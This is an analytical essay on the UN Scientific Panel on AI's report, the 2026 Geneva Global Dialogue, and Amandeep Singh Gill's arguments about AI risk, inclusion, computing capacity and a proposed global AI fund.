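The sharpest criticism came a week after publication from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so the criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea. They argue that the panel hasn't shown that it is independent. It names its donors but not the amounts or conditions, and it doesn't publish declarations of members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database. They also want a "clear firewall" between the panel's scientific work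 and its secretariat, because ODET has policy aims of its own.

The separate drafting team is only part of such a firewall, because ODET still coordinates the work and raises the money. The critics are right about disclosure. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would let people judge objections like Ukraine's for themselves.

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to record. At the launch, Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but it doesn't answer the complaint. If a report contains only what 40 people can accept, governments can't tell what those people disagreed about. The report has a chapter on gaps in the evidence, but these are different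 from disputes among experts.

Their charge that the panel favours advanced AI and catastrophic risk over everyday harm is weaker, because five of the panel's eight headline findings are about other matters, such as neglected languages, unequal capacity and human rights. They also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models but then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is only partly fair, because many of the figures on progress come from Epoch AI and METR, research organisations that don't build leading models. The objection applies better to the cybersecurity section, because developers had restricted access to some of the models it describes.

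### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel's report was ready five days before the first Global Dialogue, which was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July alongside ITU's annual AI for Good summit. Governments had set this timetable in the founding resolution, which largely explains why the panel hurried.

ODET has little formal power over the Dialogue. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The co-chairs for the Geneva meeting were El Salvador and Estonia. The Dialogue includes speeches by governments, a presentation of the panel's work, and discussions with companies, researchers and civil society. Governments don't have to negotiate a joint text.

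The next session, in New York in 2027, will be harder. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will inform the review of the Compact. Gill or his successor may help organise those talks, but only governments can agree to the result.

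## Gill's arguments about AI risk and global governance

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, less than two weeks after the Geneva Dialogue, Gill called for cooperation grounded in science, inclusive policy and capacity-building, according to the United Nations. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) reports that he said AI investment worldwide was approaching $1 trillion in 2026 and set three priorities: training people, turning the global South's experience of building data centres into models for others to copy, and starting with projects that bring quick benefits, such as a Chinese tool for early warning of disasters. In an interview at the conference, *AI capacity building should put people and dignity first* (2026), he argued that countries can take part in the age of AI "with dignity" only if they have real understanding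 and capability of their own.

These accounts of the visit contain almost nothing about the dangers of AI, though Guterres told the same conference that AI could become one of humanity's greatest risks (*Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, 2026). The difference may be partly due to Gill's hosts, since China promotes AI capacity-building abroad, but he has kept to similar priorities with Indian and American audiences.

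### The risks he names

Gill warns most often about the concentration of power. In September 2023 he told Peltz (2023), in *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, that he worried AI would bring "more concentration of tech and economic power in a few hands". He added that the people holding that power might mean well, but that democracy depends on competition and openness. In May 2026 he told a Seattle audience that AI's power and wealth were concentrated in a few zip codes, according to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026).

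Gill usually treats the concentration of power in AI and the exclusion of poorer countries as one problem. In a lecture in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, he compared stocks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI. He said that all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 the year before, while one mid-level Chinese university had 1,200 and Meta had 600,000, according to ThePrint's *AI both 'idiot' and 'savant', can replace human experts with virtual workers* (2026). But the two problems need different remedies. Giving African researchers more chips would ease their exclusion without reducing Meta's power. Gill has detailed proposals for capacity-building but much vaguer ones for concentration, mainly that governments should promote a more diverse and competitive industry.

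Gill's firmest position is on autonomous weapons, the subject of UN talks he once chaired. Shortly before the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, he said in NDTV's *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic* that such weapons "should be avoided", and noted that Guterres had called for a ban. He also thought the world wasn't ready for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Seattle he warned more broadly that AI could lower the threshold for conflict and start uncontrollable escalation. But the scientific panel is not allowed to deal with military AI, and the Global Dialogue covers only civilian uses, so neither of the UN's new AI bodies can take up the one restriction he clearly supports.

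Gill mentions misuse regularly but briefly, mostly in the form of deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks. In 2023 he told Fox News that "rushed deployment" worried him most, and gave the example of decisions about prisoners or patients based on biased or incomplete data (*UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*). By May 2026 he was warning that AI might soon get past cybersecurity defences, and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had kept from general release for that reason.

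In the same speech, Gill called AI a "relatively minor risk" for now but said it could become a "systemic risk". Six weeks later, the panel described successful attacks on widely used coding agents and severe harm to some chatbot users. Gill may have meant that today's risk is minor compared with what may follow. If he meant that current harms are small, the panel's evidence counts against that claim.

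### Loss of control and extinction

When Gill talks about losing control, he usually means that people will give up their own judgement and attention. In July 2022, days before he became envoy, he told Swissinfo (*If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy*) that virtual worlds might draw people away from real problems, and that he hoped for a turn towards technology that preserves human agency. When NDTV asked him in 2026 about machines taking over, he replied, "My worry really is not about robots taking over humanity," and said he was more worried about people losing touch with each other and with themselves. AI safety researchers, however, generally use "loss of control" to mean that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.

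Gill has said very little in public about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the New Delhi lecture he listed it among the "unknowns", along with the difficulty of understanding how models behave. He described AI's outputs as "just statistical tricks, not real understanding", but he also expected AI agents to work alone for days or weeks and perhaps replace human experts. If he is right about agents, the remark about statistical tricks offers little reassurance, because a system that can run a long project unsupervised can do damage whether or not it understands anything.

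There is even less on record from Gill about extinction. The closest statement is in *Global AI race should not create a risk to humanity*, where Roy and Lohchab paraphrase him as warning against a "race to the bottom" that overlooks risks to humanity. They don't say which risks he meant. He doesn't appear to have estimated the likelihood of extinction or called for limits on building superintelligence. In BMZ Digital's interview *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill*, given after he became head of ODET, he described the choice between present and future harms as contentious and didn't take a side.

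Other UN leaders have been blunter than Gill about existential risk from AI. In June 2023 Guterres noted that scientists had called AI an existential threat and said "We must take those warnings seriously", according to *UN Secretary General recognises existential threat from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post. That same month Gill told students at Lehigh University, "Between the hype and the horror, there is a wise path." He said there were "no dystopias or utopias" and that some people wanted the public to fall for one or the other.

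Türk has the same rank as Gill, so UN protocol doesn't explain the difference. Gill may think extinction is unlikely. He also has to keep poorer countries interested in a process that many of them joined for access to AI, and they could see talk of extinction as a rich country's preoccupation. When India hosted the 2026 summit, he approved of how its agenda had "widened from extreme risk to impact".

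Gill's examples have changed with the technology. In 2022 he talked about facial recognition, social media and virtual worlds; in 2023, after ChatGPT, about hasty deployment; and in 2026 about AI agents, lost jobs and military escalation. He warned Indians that call-centre and routine software work would be lost first and that "it's going to be a tough time". His remedies have also shifted, from an emphasis on norms and accountability in interviews up to 2024 towards training, data centres and money in 2026.

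### The case for a UN role

Gill hasn't set out his case as a formal argument, but his speeches and interviews supply four premises.

1. AI's effects cross borders, so governments can't manage them separately.
2. Existing forums leave most countries out.
3. Governments need a shared scientific account of AI before they can agree on what to do.
4. Countries without skills and computing power can't take part.

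Gill concludes that the UN, as the only forum open to every country, should organise the evidence, the discussion and the help, but not regulate AI itself. In Seattle he called AI governance a "sovereign decision" for each country.

Gill told BMZ Digital that even the text of their interview would pass through servers in several countries and cables with various owners. AI models, cyberattacks and deepfakes cross borders just as easily. Other effects of AI are largely domestic, such as those of its use by a police force or a school. The UN isn't necessarily the right body to handle the effects that do cross borders. A few governments could agree among themselves, particularly since the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the figure Gill gave at Lehigh.

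The United States rejects centralised global governance of AI and voted against the scientific panel's members. Cheney (2026) reports in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* that the Trump administration is openly sceptical of multilateral rule-setting and prefers to leave AI to the market. Gill replies that the UN isn't trying to centralise anything. He told NDTV that the UN's was "not a top-down approach" and that countries would learn from one another. He told Cheney that AI governance was now more "member state-owned" and that he hoped more countries would lead parts of it.

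This is a good reply to the charge of central control, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose a rule on anyone. But the country with most of the computing power may still ignore them, and China's support can't make up for that. In July 2025 a Chinese vice foreign minister told Gill that China backed the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

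Gill was more hopeful in July 2024. In TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, he pointed out that the General Assembly had adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, one proposed by the United States and one by China, and that each country had supported the other's. He saw a "window of opportunity" to avoid a cold war over AI. But in February 2026, the United States voted against a list of scientists.

### Who is left out

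The evidence on exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven of the 193 member states were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*.

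The figure of seven is less striking than it sounds, because the sample included a statement by the G7 group of rich democracies, and only the G7's seven members could have been party to everything. The figure of 118 is more informative, but Gill overstates what it shows. In May 2025 he told a UN meeting that these countries "remain largely absent from governance discussions", in *Opening Statement at ECOSOC Special Meeting on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the same speech he praised the African Union's AI strategy, a guide by Southeast Asian governments and a Latin American declaration, which between them involve many of the 118. UNESCO also had a global recommendation on AI ethics from 2021. It would be fairer to say that most countries had no seat in the talks where the leading AI powers discussed the most advanced systems.

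Some people think a small group of capable states should lead on AI governance because it can act faster. Wallach, an ethicist who has long argued for international AI governance, raised this with Gill in February 2023, in *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*. He doubted that the UN could lead, given how slowly it works, and thought others might have to. Gill conceded that consensus takes time and called this "a tradeoff that we must embrace". If like-minded countries talk only to each other, he said, "we are leaving some people behind". He thought the UN could move faster with better preparation, outside experts and flexible use of its rules.

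His reply is mostly about fairness, and it doesn't show that the UN can act quickly enough in an emergency. But small groups of governments and the UN can do different jobs. A few governments with strong technical institutes could agree within weeks on how to test a dangerous model, and the UN could then help other countries understand and use the tests. Gill's record is compatible with this division of labour, although he hasn't explicitly proposed it.

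The UN has at least brought more countries into the discussion, though attendance is a weak measure of influence. Gill told the Geneva Dialogue that more than 170 countries were represented, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He added that inclusion was "not a one-shot" and that his office would coordinate the next session's secretariat, a job that ITU and UNESCO did in 2026.

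### Shared science at the speed of AI

Gill told TIME that governments need "almost constant 'software reboots'" of their understanding, and presented the scientific panel as part of the solution. A shared understanding would help officials who now have to choose between companies' claims and campaigners' warnings. But governments don't always need one to agree, since they adopted both 2024 resolutions and the Global Digital Compact before the panel existed.

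Knowledge also doesn't guarantee agreement. Gill's favourite precedent is the London disarmament talks of the mid-1950s, where he thinks the Soviet Union and the United States missed a chance to prevent the nuclear arms race. Both governments already knew how destructive the weapons were. They mainly lacked trust and a political bargain. On AI, governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Better evidence can narrow the disagreements about risks and safeguards, but the disagreement over who sets the safeguards is about power.

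The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. In November 2026 the research organisation METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, time horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year.

If the panel finished collecting evidence in April, when the best systems could handle eight-hour tasks, the best systems would be able to handle tasks of about 14 hours by the time it published its report in July. By the following April, they would be able to handle tasks of about 80 hours. An official who still relied on the report for a picture of current AI would be planning for systems that can do a day's work, when companies were already selling systems that can do two weeks' work.

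A yearly report can still be useful if it concentrates on information that goes out of date slowly. It can give governments the rate of change and explain what another year at that rate would mean. It can also identify problems that persist from one model to the next. Bengio told the Geneva Dialogue, for instance, that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow instructions or laws. METR's trend also comes largely from software tasks, and Africa's shortage of chips and the poor quality of translation into neglected languages don't change tenfold in a year.

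For fast-moving dangers such as cyberattacks, the panel would do better to issue the short briefs that its founding resolution allows, several times a year. Governments would have to act on them at home, because the Dialogue meets only once a year, for up to two days (Digital Watch, *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2025). Gill's standard of "almost constant" updates is a good one, but the UN's current timetable falls well short of it.

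### Skills, computing power and the global fund

Gill told the Geneva meeting that "dialogues are monologues" without capacity. This is only partly true. Countries can negotiate without GPUs, and developing countries helped to lead the talks on the Compact and the panel and co-chaired the Dialogue. But checking what a company says about its model takes skilled people and computing power. Ressa told the same meeting that most governments couldn't yet test or audit AI systems for themselves. Those governments can take part in the diplomacy, but they have to rely on others for the facts about AI systems.

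In the Compact, governments asked Guterres for ways to pay for capacity-building. ODET led the work, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, and Guterres submitted the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025). Its aim is to bring every country up to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The voluntary options include a global fund, bonds, co-financing with other lenders or donors, and debt forgiveness, which would free money that poor governments now spend on repayments. A separate platform, also voluntary, would coordinate the help on offer.

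In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, to cover skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems, according to the United Nations text. Gill said in his lecture that the fund would support 80 to 90 under-resourced countries and help them adapt open-source models to local needs. The fund wouldn't pay for them to build leading models.

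Dividing $3 billion equally would give each country between $33 million and $38 million. If an advanced AI chip costs about $30,000, each country could buy a little over 1,000, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff. By Gill's count, that is more chips than all of Africa had in 2025, so the money could help local researchers substantially, but it wouldn't be enough for any of these countries to rival Meta.

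The fund is still a proposal. In Geneva in July 2026, a year after the financing report, Guterres said he would "shortly submit" recommendations for it to the Assembly. He asked governments to support it and announced no pledges. He reported more progress on a cheaper project, a network of centres for sharing AI training and expertise, for which more than 20 governments had nominated institutions. Gill argued in Shanghai that nobody should judge the network by how its funding compares with the vast sums going into AI, because its value lies in countries learning from one another. His argument is reasonable for training, but peer learning can't supply computing power.

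### Whether talk can restrain companies

Wallach also said that some technology companies are more powerful than all but a few states. Gill agreed that digital companies had concentrated wealth and power in a new way. He said that governments are supposed to represent the companies on their soil, but that the diplomats who negotiate at the UN often don't consult the ministries that understand technology. He proposed bringing companies and other outsiders into the discussions.

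A remaining objection is that a company can attend a voluntary dialogue, agree politely and carry on as before. Gill acknowledged this problem to TIME, saying that if commitments "are only voluntary, then the accountability gap increases", but he also said that binding rules are hard to negotiate at present. He has suggested three ways softer methods might work. In 2022 he spoke of the "soft pressure" of facing other people's scrutiny at regular meetings. In 2023 he told Peltz that governments could link AI commitments to human rights treaties they had already signed, which would create "compliance pressure". In 2024 he suggested that company staff might leave a meeting convinced that something was wrong and "just do what needs to be done", even if they wouldn't admit it for fear of inviting regulation.

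The treaty argument is the strongest because it rests on existing legal duties. But those duties fall on governments, so a company faces this pressure only if its own government is willing to apply it, and most of the leading companies are American. Scrutiny could work where a company cares about its reputation or wants customers abroad. Quiet persuasion is almost impossible to check from outside because, according to Gill, companies may not want to say why they changed their behavior. He gave TIME no example of a company that had changed.
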